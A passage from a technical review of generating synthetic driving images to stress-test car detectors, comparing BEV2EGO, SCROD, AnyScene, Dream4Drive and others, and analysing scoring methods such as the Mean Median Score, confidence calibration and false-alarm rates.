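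If 5.5% of images were faulty at random, the chance that at least five of a scene's nine images were faulty would be about 1 in 20,000, so faults would rarely distort the median over the nine. But faults may cluster in particular scenes. If the generator often extends a car seen from the front into a van, its error will look like an error by the detector, as can happen with PromptAttack.

Such clusters could coincide with the rare scenes testers most want to examine. BEV2EGO's ControlNet was trained on ordinary driving photographs, which contain few cars sideways on a highway and few cars on beaches. Eshratifar and colleagues tested a related case by generating likely and unlikely surroundings for objects, such as a chair in a room or in the sky. Growth was almost the same for both, at 0.041 and 0.044 with their ControlNet. But the images with unlikely surroundings were less realistic, with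 a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rising from 7.1 to 10.5. The experiment did not vary the object's angle, so it cannot show whether unusual views make growth worse.

Despite their faults, AIDOVECL's images can help train a detector. Kazemi and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on real photographs, then on the same photographs plus one outpainted version of each. The detector's mAP on real images rose from 81% to 87%. Four other detectors gained at most two percentage points, and some of the improvement may have come from the larger training set. An image can be good enough for training but not for testing. A few wrong boxes among thousands of training images do little harm, but nine wrong boxes in one test scene can create a false finding.

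### What newer image models change

Models released since Stable Diffusion 1.5 preserve objects' outlines better, but not perfectly. Zhao and colleagues compared several models on 250 test cases, with four images per case. They used SAM to measure how much the object's outline in the generated image differed from the true one.

| Model | Outline error |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 0.317 |
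| BrushNet | 0.190 |
| FLUX Fill | 0.095 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.086 |
| LayerDiffuse | 0.046 |

FLUX Fill, a general model with 12 billion parameters, has less than a third of the error of the older inpainting model. Zhao and colleagues' method does slightly better with a base model of 0.8 billion parameters, because it adapts the meaning of the object's name to the particular object in the picture. Training for this specific task can matter as much as model size. However, the test cases covered many kinds of object and did not focus on cars in traffic.

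In *Preserving Subject Clarity in Image Outpainting with Multiscale Wavelet Supervision*, Neog, Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar faults in current models such as FLUX.1 Fill, which still soften edges, change textures and invent structures. They trained a LoRA for the newer FLUX.2 with an extra loss that emphasised fine detail in the main object. The extra loss reduced their measure of error around the object by 3.0% on average compared with the same LoRA trained without it.

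These results are only indirectly relevant to BEV2EGO, because Neog and colleagues study objects cut off by the edge of the picture. Their model is supposed to continue the visible part of the object, whereas a background generator must not extend a complete car. A model that did well in their tests could still over-generate in BEV2EGO.

Some of the newest editing systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, redraw the entire picture, so Neog and colleagues had to paste the original region back into GPT-Image-2's images. They did not do this for the other models because it could hide errors in the object and at its boundary. A detector test could use the same step to guarantee that the cars' pixels are correct, but if the model has enlarged a car, the extra bodywork will remain visible around the pasted original. The tester should therefore check the car's outline in the generated image before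 pasting the original back.

Boreiko and colleagues designed both pipelines so that better components could replace the existing ones. Replacing the background generator would mean retraining the road control, since a ControlNet made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not fit a model with a different internal structure, such as FLUX. About 5,400 suitable photographs may not be enough to do this for a much larger model.

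## Generators that draw the whole scene and tools that edit a real one

BEV2EGO makes the cars and the background with separate models, and many of its faults arise where the two meet. A car can grow beyond its outline or look too sharp for the fog around it. A network trained on driving recordings can instead draw the road, the traffic and the surroundings together from a layout. Other tools add a single object to a recording of a real street. Researchers have developed both approaches mainly to make training data, so most measurements cover ordinary traffic and few cover the rare combinations needed for a stress test.

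### From a layout to several camera views

Swerdlow, Xu and Zhou (2023), in *Street-View Image Generation from a Bird's-Eye View Layout*, introduced BEVGen, which they believe was the first model to generate street images from a bird's-eye view (BEV) layout. They trained one version on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recordings from American and Asian streets, each 20 seconds long and filmed by six cameras around a car. The layout covers 80 by 80 metres and consists of 21 stacked grids. Fourteen mark the positions of features such as lane lines, cars and pedestrians, and the other seven hold details of each object, such as its size.

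BEVGen compresses the layout into a grid of 16 by 16 codes and each camera image into a grid of 14 by 25 codes. Each layout code covers a patch of ground 5 metres square, and each image code covers 16 by 16 pixels. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the image codes one after another. For each new code, it assigns different weights to the layout codes and the image codes already produced, a step called attention.

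The network needs to know which part of the map belongs to which part of the image, so Swerdlow and colleagues build the camera geometry into these weights. Every image code has a viewing direction, which the program calculates from the camera's settings and orientation. Every layout code has a direction from the vehicle. The program adds a term to the attention between two codes:

added term = cosine of the angle between their directions + a learned adjustment

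The cosine is 1 for a patch of road along the viewing direction, 0.5 for one at 60° to it and −1 for one directly behind. The same term connects image codes from different cameras, which helps the generator draw the same car in neighbouring cameras' images where their views overlap.

Swerdlow and colleagues measured agreement between camera views with software that finds matching points where neighbouring images overlap, then added up the confidence scores for the matches. BEVGen's images scored 5.65 on nuScenes, compared with 12.86 for the real ones. The measure does not check that the perspective shifts correctly from one camera to the next. Agreement between views matters for detectors that combine several cameras, but not for the single-image detectors that Boreiko and colleagues tested with BEV2EGO.

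MagicDrive, published in 2024, uses a diffusion model instead. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SyntheOcc*, explain that it converts the numbers describing each 3D box into a code like that of a text prompt, and handles the road map separately. SyntheOcc, their own diffusion model, keeps the views consistent by letting each one draw on its neighbours, as MagicDrive also does:

features of a view = its own features + attention to the left view + attention to the right view

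Li and colleagues argue that box codes give weak control because the network has to learn where each box belongs in the picture. A mask painted in the camera view fixes the position but does not show which object is in front. In one of their examples, a ControlNet with such a mask merged two overlapping parked cars into one car at the wrong angle. This would spoil a test of partly hidden cars, because a detector that correctly reported one car would be marked as missing the other.

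SyntheOcc replaces the single mask with 256 masks at different depths, about 20 centimetres apart and reaching out to 50 metres. It starts from an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes and labels each one as car, road, empty and so on. For a pixel (u, v) and a depth d, the program reverses the camera projection to find the matching point in space:

point = K⁻¹ × (u × d, v × d, d)

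It then reads the label of the cube at that point. In the invented scene where a red car partly hides a blue one, a pixel in the overlap would have the label "car" at about 20 metres and again at about 25 metres. The input therefore contains both cars, including the hidden part of the blue one.

An occupancy grid is far harder to draw by hand than a map, so *AnyScene* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates the grid too. It starts from a layout, a flat image of 256 by 256 cells, each 0.4 metres wide, with channels for ten classes of object and five kinds of road marking or surface. A diffusion model turns this into a 3D grid and adds what the layout lacks, such as buildings and trees.

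AnyScene then renders the grid from each camera as a map of labels and a map of coordinates. These maps guide Wan2.1, a general video generator with 14 billion parameters. The system draws the three front views together, then the rear-left and rear-right views, and finally the rear view, using the neighbouring views it has already drawn. All six views depend on the same grid, so a car's position in the scene should be consistent across them.

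A tester can edit such a layout like a picture, for instance by painting in a pedestrian or closing a lane. Zhang and colleagues also made layouts from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, and placed vehicles in one of them by hand. This approach is much closer to BEV2EGO's than generating images from recorded traffic is.

However, the layout leaves out several attributes that BEV2EGO controls. It has a class for cars but none for coupes or SUVs, and no channel for colour. AnyScene's text prompts set the weather and lighting of the whole scene, so they cannot reliably make one car purple and the car next to it white.

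The layout also represents angles coarsely. Turning a 4-metre car by 10° moves each end by about 35 centimetres, which is less than one cell. A car's footprint looks the same from front and back. If the car is moving, the sequence of layouts shows which way it faces, but the direction of a parked car is left to the model. AnyScene would therefore be a poor tool for reproducing a failure as narrow as FCOS's on the purple coupe.

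### Checking the images with a trained detector

Researchers usually test whether a generator follows its layouts by running a detector on its images. They generate new images from the layouts of real validation recordings, apply a detector trained on real images, and compare its output with the layouts. Comparing the detector's score on these images with its score on the original recordings shows how much accuracy was lost.

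Most of these detectors combine several cameras and return 3D boxes. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres. The benchmark calculates mAP from these matches, so a car drawn at the wrong angle can still count as found. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with five errors measured on the objects that the detector finds:

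NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) over position, size, orientation, speed and attributes) / 10

Each error is capped at 1. The "attributes" here are states such as parked or moving.

The table also includes two systems from other works. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Dream4Drive, which redraws real recordings and can add objects to them. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares six driving generators, including MagicDrive and DiST-4D, on a common benchmark. Two of the checking models, CVT and FB-Occ, return maps and occupancy grids instead of boxes, and their scores are IoUs averaged over the test data.

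| Generator | Input | Checking model and score | Generated images | Real images | Share of real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVGen | Layout | CVT, road area | 50.2 | 66.3 | 76% |
| BEVGen | Layout | CVT, vehicle area | 5.9 | 27.5 | 21% |
| SyntheOcc | Occupancy grid | FB-Occ, mean IoU | 25.5 | 39.3 | 65% |
| MagicDrive, in WorldLens | Boxes and road map | BEVFusion, NDS | 22.4 | 44.7 | 50% |
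| DiST-4D, in WorldLens | Layout and real frames | BEVFusion, NDS | 33.2 | 44.7 | 74% |
| Dream4Drive | Depth and edges of the real video, rendered objects | StreamPETR, NDS | 39.1 | 47.9 | 82% |
| Dream4Drive | As above | StreamPETR, mAP | 24.4 | 36.1 | 68% |
| AnyScene | Occupancy grid and a real first frame | BEVFormer, mAP | 27.7 | Not given | – |

Liang and colleagues call the figure of 44.7 an "empirical max", which is presumably the score on real footage.

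The generators can't be ranked by these percentages, because they receive very different amounts of information. Dream4Drive reached 82% with an input that already contains the depth and outlines of the real street, while BEVGen had only a map. Of the six WorldLens models, the two that receive real frames, DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2, have the highest detection scores. A tester who invents a new layout has no real frame of it, so models that depend on one would probably do worse than their scores suggest.

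Dream4Drive's result also depends on the choice of score. It keeps 82% of the NDS but only 68% of the mAP, because half of the NDS depends on how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds, and those errors grew only moderately. The average position error rose from 69 to 79 centimetres, and the average orientation error, taken over all classes, rose from about 32° on real images to about 38°. With an orientation error that large even on real images, StreamPETR cannot be used to confirm that a generated car is at −80° rather than −70°.

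AnyScene's mAP of 27.7 is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't list BEVFormer's score on the real images. Swerdlow and colleagues tested BEVFormer on the real nuScenes validation set and got an mAP of 25.7 for the tiny version and 37.0 for the small one. AnyScene's score would be 108% of the first and 75% of the second. The comparison with other generators is more informative if they were all tested with the same detector and similar inputs. MagicDrive scored 11.9, its successor MagicDrive-V2 scored 18.2, and GenieDrive, another generator that works from occupancy grids, scored 19.2.

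Human ratings of realism are a poor substitute for this check. When people rated the WorldLens videos for realism, OpenDWM came first, with an average of 2.76 out of 10, but it had the lowest detection score of the six models, just below MagicDrive's. Liang and colleagues suspect that training on several datasets made OpenDWM's images more varied but less like nuScenes, which the detector depends on. If so, part of its low score comes from an unfamiliar style rather than misplaced cars.

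### One score with two possible causes

A detector's score on generated images depends on the generator as well as the detector. Suppose for simplicity that a detector never finds an object that the generator has drawn badly. Then

share of objects found = share drawn correctly × share of correctly drawn objects found

A detector that finds 90% of cars in real images might find 60% in generated ones. A researcher measuring how well the generator follows its layouts assumes that the detector still finds 90% of correctly drawn cars, and concludes that the generator drew only two-thirds of them correctly. Someone stress-testing the detector instead assumes that the generator drew every car correctly, and concludes that the detector's rate has dropped to 60%. The same measurement can't support both conclusions.

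In the SyntheOcc experiments, Li and colleagues interpret drops in FB-Occ's score in two ways. The score fell from 39.3 on the real validation images to 25.5 on SyntheOcc's copies, and they treat this drop as a measure of the generator's accuracy. They then generated the same scenes in different weather and light, and they treat the further drops as weaknesses of FB-Occ.

| Prompted condition | FB-Occ score |
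|---|---|
| Daytime | 25.5 |
| Sandstorm | 22.9 |
| Snow | 18.3 |
| Fog | 10.3 |
| Night | 10.0 |
| Rain | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that FB-Occ generalizes poorly to unusual weather, and that fog, rain and darkness lowered its scores most because they reduce visibility. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the order, since the nuScenes recordings include rain and night but no snow or sandstorms, yet the scores were lowest for rain and night. Perhaps the generator made the rain unrealistically heavy, or stopped following the occupancy grid when it darkened the scene. Testing FB-Occ on the real rainy recordings could help settle this. If it scored far above 10 on them, the generated rain would be the most likely cause of the low score.

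Using a different detector for the check than for the test only partly helps, because many of these detectors were trained on the same nuScenes recordings as the generators, so they may all lack training on the same views. The check is therefore least reliable for the rare scenes that a stress test is meant to cover. The detector may miss a correctly drawn car at an unusual angle, which would then look like the generator's error.

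AnyScene allows one check that doesn't need a detector. Zhang and colleagues flattened the generated occupancy grid and compared it with the layout they had entered. The IoU was 69% for occupied area overall and 52% averaged over the 15 channels. The second figure is lower partly because a thin line or a pedestrian covers so few cells that an error of one cell can remove most of the overlap. A tester could use this check to reject scenes before spending time on the video. But it doesn't cover the final images, and the video generator could still leave out a car that is in the grid.

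### Layouts unlike the training data

All the scores in the comparison come from recorded layouts, in which cars mostly follow lanes and keep their distance. A generator could score well on these partly by drawing typical traffic. To be useful for stress tests, it must also follow unusual layouts, such as one with a car sideways across a motorway, even if the training recordings contain no such scene.

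The published evidence on whether generated images follow layout changes is mostly pictures. Swerdlow and colleagues moved cars in two existing layouts and also generated images from layouts made in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Zhang and colleagues show scenes generated from edited layouts and from OpenStreetMap. The images seem to follow the changes, but we can't tell from a few chosen pictures how often a model puts a misplaced car back in its lane or leaves it out.

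Li and colleagues acknowledge that most SyntheOcc images reuse a recorded layout, sometimes with small manual edits, because the occupancy grids come from the dataset's own labels. They generated only a few rare layouts, including a row of traffic cones across the lane. VAD, a model that plans a vehicle's path from camera images, chose a suitable path around the cones when told to turn left. This single success is weak evidence about either model. SyntheOcc also failed to draw clearly separate people in a crowd.

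Some measurements suggest that generators do worse on things that appear less often in their training data. Scores on BEVGen's images were 76% of those on real images for road area, but only 21% for vehicles. Roads fill much of almost every image, while vehicles are smaller and vary in position, so frequency is only one possible reason for the difference. When Li and colleagues trained SyntheOcc with more images of rare object classes, FB-Occ's score on the generated images rose from 24.4 to 25.5. This also suggests that frequency matters, but the gain is small and concerns rare objects, not rare arrangements of common ones.

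In one WorldLens test, the layout can depart from the recordings because a planning model drives through the generated scene and its decisions determine what the generator draws next. With the best generator tested, the planner completed an average of only 13.5% of a route before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. On generated copies of recorded drives, by contrast, the planner's predicted paths were almost as accurate as the benchmark's upper limit, with an error of 0.53 compared with 0.51. Liang and colleagues attribute the failures on longer routes to the generated scenes. The planner may also contribute, since small steering errors add up when it controls the vehicle, and the benchmark gives no result for the same routes with real images.

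Testing directly whether a generator follows rare layouts would take fairly little work. A researcher could take one recorded scene, turn a single car through the 19 angles in BEV2EGO's grid and generate nine images at each angle. People could then fit a 3D model of a car to each of the 171 images and measure how far its angle and position differ from the layout. If the errors grew as the car turned away from the direction of its lane, the generator would be favouring typical traffic over the layout. Repeating the test with cars outside their lanes or unusually close together would show which kinds of rare scene the generator can produce.

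### Adding an object to a real recording

A tester can add one object to an existing recording instead of generating a whole street. Several earlier tools, including MObI (2025), do this from a reference picture of the object and a 3D box that gives its position, size and heading. Zeng and colleagues consider these tools unsuitable for detectors with several cameras because they edit only one view. Dream4Drive uses a complete 3D model of the object, so ordinary rendering software can draw it from every camera's viewpoint.

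The 3D models come from images of real objects. One program cuts an object out of a recording, an image generator draws it from other sides, and a third program builds a 3D shape from these views. The hidden sides are still guesses, as they are when SCROD rotates a car from one photograph, but the shape stays the same at every angle. SCROD's rotation model fills in the hidden sides again for each view, so a change in the detector's output between two angles could come from differences in how the car was drawn rather than from the angle.

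Dream4Drive adds an object as follows:

1. The tester places the 3D model in the recorded scene by giving a 3D box for each frame.
2. Rendering software uses the known positions and settings of the cameras to draw the object and its outline in each view.
3. Other programs extract the depth, surface directions and edges of the background.
4. A diffusion model redraws the video from these five maps and can add shadows and reflections.

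The box gives an exact position and heading, but an object can still end up inside a wall or facing the wrong way. Zeng and colleagues chose positions by having a multimodal language model search 700 recordings for a clear, straight path and suggest a starting point. People checked the suggestions for the seven scenes used. The team set the heading by rendering the object, correcting its angle and rendering it again, which took about 15 seconds per scene. Dream4Drive cannot automatically guarantee that the object stays on the road and avoids other traffic.

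Searching for clear paths makes the placement safer but excludes many scenes a tester would want, because the instructions require the whole direction to stay free of vehicles and pedestrians throughout the video. A car emerging from behind a van would break this rule. The paper includes a few examples of close following and near-collisions, so the method can produce harder scenes if a person arranges them.

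After redrawing, the object may no longer match its box exactly. Zeng and colleagues compared the full method with simply pasting the rendered object into the video, which keeps its position and angle but adds no shadows. They trained detectors on each kind of data and tested them on real images. With longer training, the detectors trained on pasted objects had orientation errors about 1° smaller, which the team thinks is because pasted objects match their boxes perfectly. With the shortest training, the detectors trained on redrawn objects had smaller errors, so any shift caused by redrawing is probably small.

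Redrawing gave higher mAP scores than pasting. With the shortest training, mAP was 36.1 for real data alone, 40.1 with 420 extra samples containing pasted objects and 40.7 with 420 redrawn ones. With three times as much training, the scores were 43.1, 43.1 and 44.5 respectively. These scores show only how useful the samples are for training. To check whether an inserted car looks natural enough for a fair test, a tester could run the detector on both the pasted and redrawn versions. If it finds the redrawn car but misses the pasted one, the cause may be the missing shadow or another flaw in the pasting.

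An edited recording keeps the street, traffic and camera position of a real drive. The other cars also serve as a control, because the tester knows whether the detector found them before the edit. But Dream4Drive also redraws the background, so its pixels differ from those in the recording. The tester should run the detector on the original video, a redrawn version without the new object and a redrawn version with it. If the detector misses cars in the second video that it found in the original, the redrawing has affected the result.

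Editing a real recording means giving up most control over the background. A city street cannot become a beach or a motorway, and the lighting and existing traffic stay much as they were. Zeng and colleagues used style transfer, which changes the look of an image, to make scenes rainy or dark. This widens the choice a little but brings back the uncertainty about generated weather. A tester who needs a purple coupe on a snowy street must still find a snowy recording or rely on a model to make one.

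### Choosing between the methods

The table compares BEV2EGO with one example of each alternative. The realism entries are judgements based on the faults described for each method, since nobody has compared the three on the same scenes.

| | Cut-outs with a generated background (BEV2EGO) | Whole scene from a layout (AnyScene) | Object added to a recording (Dream4Drive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the objects | Type, colour, angle, size and position of each car | Class and position of every object; coarse angles; no colour for a single car | Exact shape, colour and pose of the added object |
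| Control of the background | Road map and text prompt | Road map and text prompt | Limited to existing recordings |
| Realism | Lighting may differ between the cars and their surroundings | Objects and surroundings drawn together; small objects may be poor | Real street and traffic, with a generated finish |
| Label accuracy | Good if the car keeps its outline | Uncertain for rare layouts | Good, apart from small shifts during redrawing |
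| Cost | About 49 seconds per new cut-out and 5 seconds per background | A 14-billion-parameter model and further training on driving data | About 40 seconds per video, plus a 3D model and a suitable recording |

The Dream4Drive time is for 33 frames from six cameras on an H200, a newer and faster graphics card than the A100 used for the cut-out times. It excludes the search for suitable recordings, which took nearly two hours for all 700 but is needed only once.

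BEV2EGO and object insertion are better for testing narrow failures that depend on a car's colour, type and angle, because AnyScene's layouts cannot specify those attributes precisely. If people check that the images match the layout, AnyScene is more suitable for testing whole traffic situations, such as whether a detector works at a busy junction with a blocked lane.

Object insertion can also help explain a failure found with BEV2EGO. If a detector misses a purple coupe on a generated street, the tester can render a 3D model of a purple coupe at the same angle and add it to a real recording. If the detector misses the coupe again, the generated background probably didn't cause the first failure. If it finds the coupe, the tester can try several other recordings before deciding whether the background or BEV2EGO's drawing of the car caused the first failure.

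## Scoring a detector over repeated generations

One test image cannot show a systematic error, whichever method generates it. For SCROD, Boreiko and colleagues generated 16 images of a brown sports car in a forest, with the same angle and size but a new seed each time. Faster R-CNN recognised the car in only one image. In the others it labelled the car a boat, a bench, a bed or a train, or missed it. A tester who generated only the successful image would have concluded that the detector could handle this scene.

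With only one image per scene, a random failure can look like a systematic one. Suppose a detector fails at random on 10% of the images of every scene. In a test of 1,200 scenes with one image each, about 120 scenes would look like failures. If the tester instead generated nine images per scene and counted only scenes with at least five failures, about one scene would look like a failure.

### SCROD's error rate

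SCROD's measure is the share of images in which the detector gives the car a wrong label or misses it:

error rate = images with a wrong or missing label / all images of the scene

For the brown sports car, this is 15/16, or 94%. Boreiko and colleagues also pool images across an attribute, for instance by combining images of a sports car in all colours at one angle.

The error rate treats all errors alike. RetinaNet labelled an orange smart car on a rainy lawn a truck or a bus in all 16 images, an error rate of 100%. It would have had the same error rate if it had missed the car every time, even though a vehicle would probably brake for something labelled a truck. Testers should therefore report wrong labels and missed cars separately.

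### The Mean Median Score

BEV2EGO uses the detector's confidence instead of counting right and wrong answers. For each image, its Mean Median Score (MMS) takes the highest confidence for "car" among the boxes that overlap the true box closely enough. It takes the median of these values over the seeds, subtracts it from one, and averages the results over several IoU thresholds:

MMS = (1 / nₜ) × Σᵢ [1 − medianⱼ (maxₖ pᵩ(y = c | xⱼ, γᵢ, bₖ, ψ))]

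| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xⱼ | The image generated with seed j; each scene has nine |
| bₖ | The detector's k-th box in that image |
| γᵢ | The i-th threshold for the IoU between a predicted box and the true one |
| nₜ | The number of thresholds; the full score uses ten, from 0.5 to 0.95 |
| y and c | The predicted class and the target class, here "car" |
| ψ | The IoU limit that non-maximum suppression uses to delete duplicates |
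| φ | The detector's weights |
| pᵩ | The detector's confidence that the box contains a car |

If no box passes the threshold, the confidence for that image is zero. MMS ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), though Boreiko and colleagues multiply their published scores by 100.

The confidences below are invented. No value in the second row is higher than the one above it, because a box that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one.

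| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at least 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| IoU at least 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

The values in the first row, in ascending order, are 0, 0.35, 0.72, 0.79, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. The median is the fifth value, 0.84, so the score at an IoU of 0.5 is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. The median of the second row is 0.41, so its score is 0.59. The MMS is the average of the scores at the two thresholds, (0.16 + 0.59) / 2 = 0.375.

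Suppose that in the seventh image the detector also returned the label "boat" with a confidence of 0.60. If the most confident label counts, the detector was wrong in the third and seventh images, so SCROD's error rate would be 2/9, or 22%. MMS uses the confidence of 0.35 for "car" even though "boat" scored higher.

### Median over seeds, mean over thresholds

Boreiko and colleagues use the median over seeds because a few unusual images barely affect it. In the example, averaging the nine confidences at an IoU of 0.5 instead of taking their median would raise the failure score from 0.16 to 0.30, mostly because of the third and seventh images. The median is the fairer summary if the generator drew those two cars badly.

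Boreiko and colleagues average over IoU thresholds because they want an unusual result at 0.5, the threshold relevant in applications, to dominate the score. The mean does this only when the detector misses the car at 0.5, since it then misses the car at the stricter thresholds too and the MMS is 1. A car found with full confidence at 0.5 but at no other threshold gets an MMS of 0.9, because 0.5 supplies only a tenth of the average. The separate score at an IoU of 0.5, which they also report and used to find the failures they illustrate, better indicates whether the detector noticed the car.

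The stricter thresholds also make the score more sensitive to errors by the image generator. In the earlier example of a car that grew to 120 by 55 pixels during outpainting, a perfect box around the enlarged car fails four of the ten thresholds, so even a detector that is fully confident in every image gets an MMS of 0.4.

### The rule for partly hidden cars

When one car hides part of another, some detectors draw a box around the visible part, while others extend it to the car's full outline. MMS accepts both by comparing each box with the full region and the visible region and using the higher IoU.

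In the earlier projection example, the red car hides 63% of the blue car's width. A tight box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.37 with the full box, so the blue car would count as missed without this rule. With it, the IoU is 1.

However, the published formula lets a box around the front car also count for the car behind. Evaluation programs for mAP match each box to at most one object, whereas MMS takes the best value among all boxes. If two cars have boxes of the same size and the front box covers two-thirds of the other, their IoU is 0.5. A confident detection of the front car could then raise the score for the car behind, even if the detector missed that car completely. This would make the most heavily hidden cars look easier to detect than they are. Assigning each box to one car before calculating the score would solve the problem.

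### Why raw confidence is hard to compare

Boreiko and colleagues describe MMS as the probability that no sufficiently overlapping box is labelled "car". But a detector's confidence is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, and two detectors can find the same cars with very different confidences.

Suppose a second detector returns the same boxes as the first but with half the confidence. Its median confidence at an IoU of 0.5 is 0.42 instead of 0.84, so its failure score is 0.58 instead of 0.16. A carmaker could make the two detectors behave identically by setting the second one's minimum confidence to half the first's.

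This change does not affect mAP, because average precision depends only on the order of the detections. In the earlier example with four boxes, halving every confidence would leave the average precision at 0.69.

Real detectors show the same effect. In 2024, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, measured calibration by sorting detections into groups with similar confidence:

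calibration error = Σ (share of detections in group) × |average confidence − precision|

Suppose 60 of 100 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.4 and 50% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 10 points. The detector is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

Kuzucu and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which adjusts confidences with a simple fitted curve, to the Deformable DETR detector. Its calibration error on COCO fell from 12.8 points to 0.9, while its mAP stayed at 44.1. They also compared 14 detectors by how far confidence differed from actual IoU. The errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 points, with Faster R-CNN at 27.0. After correction with a more flexible curve, all 14 were between 6.7 and 8.9.

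Several other works suggest that confidence depends on the design of the detector as well as its accuracy:

- *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that FCOS was better calibrated than RetinaNet on medium-sized objects, although their average precision was the same.
- Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, examined Faster R-CNN and DETR before and after steps such as removing duplicates. An earlier version of the study, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), reports that these steps turned Faster R-CNN's underconfidence about objects into overconfidence. MMS uses the confidences after these steps.
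- *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) compared four general-purpose models on plant images. The minimum confidence that best balanced precision and recall was 0.41 for SAM3 and 0.10 for OWLv2. An object detected exactly at these limits would add 0.59 to the failure score of one model and 0.90 to that of the other.

Driving images give similar results. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and darkness. The calibration error was at most 0.02 for the three YOLO models, between 0.20 and 0.28 for Faster R-CNN, and between 0.44 and 0.58 for DETR.

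The figures for YOLO may make it look better calibrated than it is. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that many detections have confidences near zero. If 900 of 1,000 boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and are all wrong, while the other 100 are overconfident by 20 percentage points, the overall calibration error is only 0.03. MMS depends mostly on the confident boxes, where such a detector is badly calibrated.

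Comparing subgroups within one detector avoids only some of these problems. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) argues that the relation between confidence and accuracy varies with box size. A higher MMS for small cars could therefore mean that the detector misses more of them, or only that it reports lower confidences for small boxes.

Calibrating every detector before the test would make their scores easier to compare, but the correction has to be fitted to images like those in the test. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction to a different dataset, Deformable DETR's calibration error on COCO rose from 12.8 to 14.2 points. A correction fitted to COCO's own validation images reduced the error to 1.3. A tester could fit the correction to a separate set of generated scenes, but it might not work for real photographs.

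### False alarms and occasional failures

MMS also doesn't penalize false alarms. A program that covered every image with boxes of every size and labelled them all "car" with a confidence of 1 would get a perfect score of 0, but a vehicle that relied on it would keep braking for cars that weren't there.

Real detectors differ in how they trade missed cars against false alarms. On Mahin and colleagues' clear-weather images, Faster R-CNN found 81% of the cars and YOLO11m found 76%. But only 48% of Faster R-CNN's car boxes were right, compared with 85% of YOLO11m's. Faster R-CNN therefore produced about 86 false alarms for every 100 real cars, and YOLO11m about 13. A measure based only on the real cars would favour Faster R-CNN. Part of the difference may come from the minimum confidence used for each model, which is another reason to compare detectors at the same rate of false alarms.

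The median has a different weakness, since it hides failures that occur in fewer than half of the images. If a detector misses the car in four of nine images and finds it with a confidence of 0.9 in the other five, its score at that threshold is 0.10. One more miss raises the score to 1, while SCROD's error rate would rise only from 44% to 56%.

The effect can be large over many scenes. If a detector has an independent 20% chance of missing the car in each image, it would miss the car in at least five of nine images in only 2% of scenes. Discounting occasional misses suits a search for systematic errors, which by definition persist across seeds. But missing a car one time in five is still a safety problem, so the average miss rate over all images should appear beside MMS.

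### What a fuller report would add

Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would remove most of the dependence on raw confidence. The tester sets each detector's minimum confidence so that it makes, for example, one false alarm per ten images, and then counts the cars it finds. In the invented example, if the minimum were 0.5 for the first detector, it would be 0.25 for the one with halved confidences, and both would find the car in seven of nine images at an IoU of 0.5.

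False alarms are easier to count on well-labelled real photographs, because an image generator may add cars that have no labels. But a limit chosen on one kind of image may produce a different false-alarm rate on another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly notes that two studies that applied limits chosen on familiar images to unfamiliar ones cannot guarantee a particular miss rate there. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points out that better calibration does not provide that guarantee either. The tester should therefore also have people check a sample of the detections on generated images to see how many are false alarms.

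Kuzucu and colleagues give a readable example of such a report. With its chosen limits, a calibrated Co-DETR detector finds 77.3% of the objects on COCO, and 89.9% of its boxes are correct. The correct boxes have an average IoU of 81.2%.

Each result also needs an uncertainty interval. Finding the car in seven of nine images gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 97% for the recall on that scene. For an average over many scenes, the tester can use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of scenes from the test, with some appearing more than once, and recalculating the average. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. The tester should draw whole scenes rather than single images, because the nine images of a scene show the same cars and are not independent evidence about other scenes.

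Finally, the report should correct for the number of subgroups. Boreiko and colleagues list scores for 55 combinations of car type and colour without intervals or a correction. At the usual 5% significance level, about three would differ significantly from the detector's average by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 55. With the standard error of about 4.5 points estimated earlier, a score would then have to differ from the average by about 15 points, instead of 9, to be significant.

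The same problem affects the highest error rates found with SCROD. If a detector truly fails on 80% of the images in each of 100 scenes, about three of those scenes will show 16 failures out of 16 by chance. Retesting those three with 16 new seeds each would give about 13 failures per scene, closer to the true rate.

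## What the tests found when detectors were compared

YOLOv5x6 made far fewer errors than Faster R-CNN in SCROD's tests, but Faster R-CNN scored much better in BEV2EGO's. Both studies used the same versions of the two detectors, so the difference must come from the images or how the detectors were scored.

### Single cars on plain backgrounds

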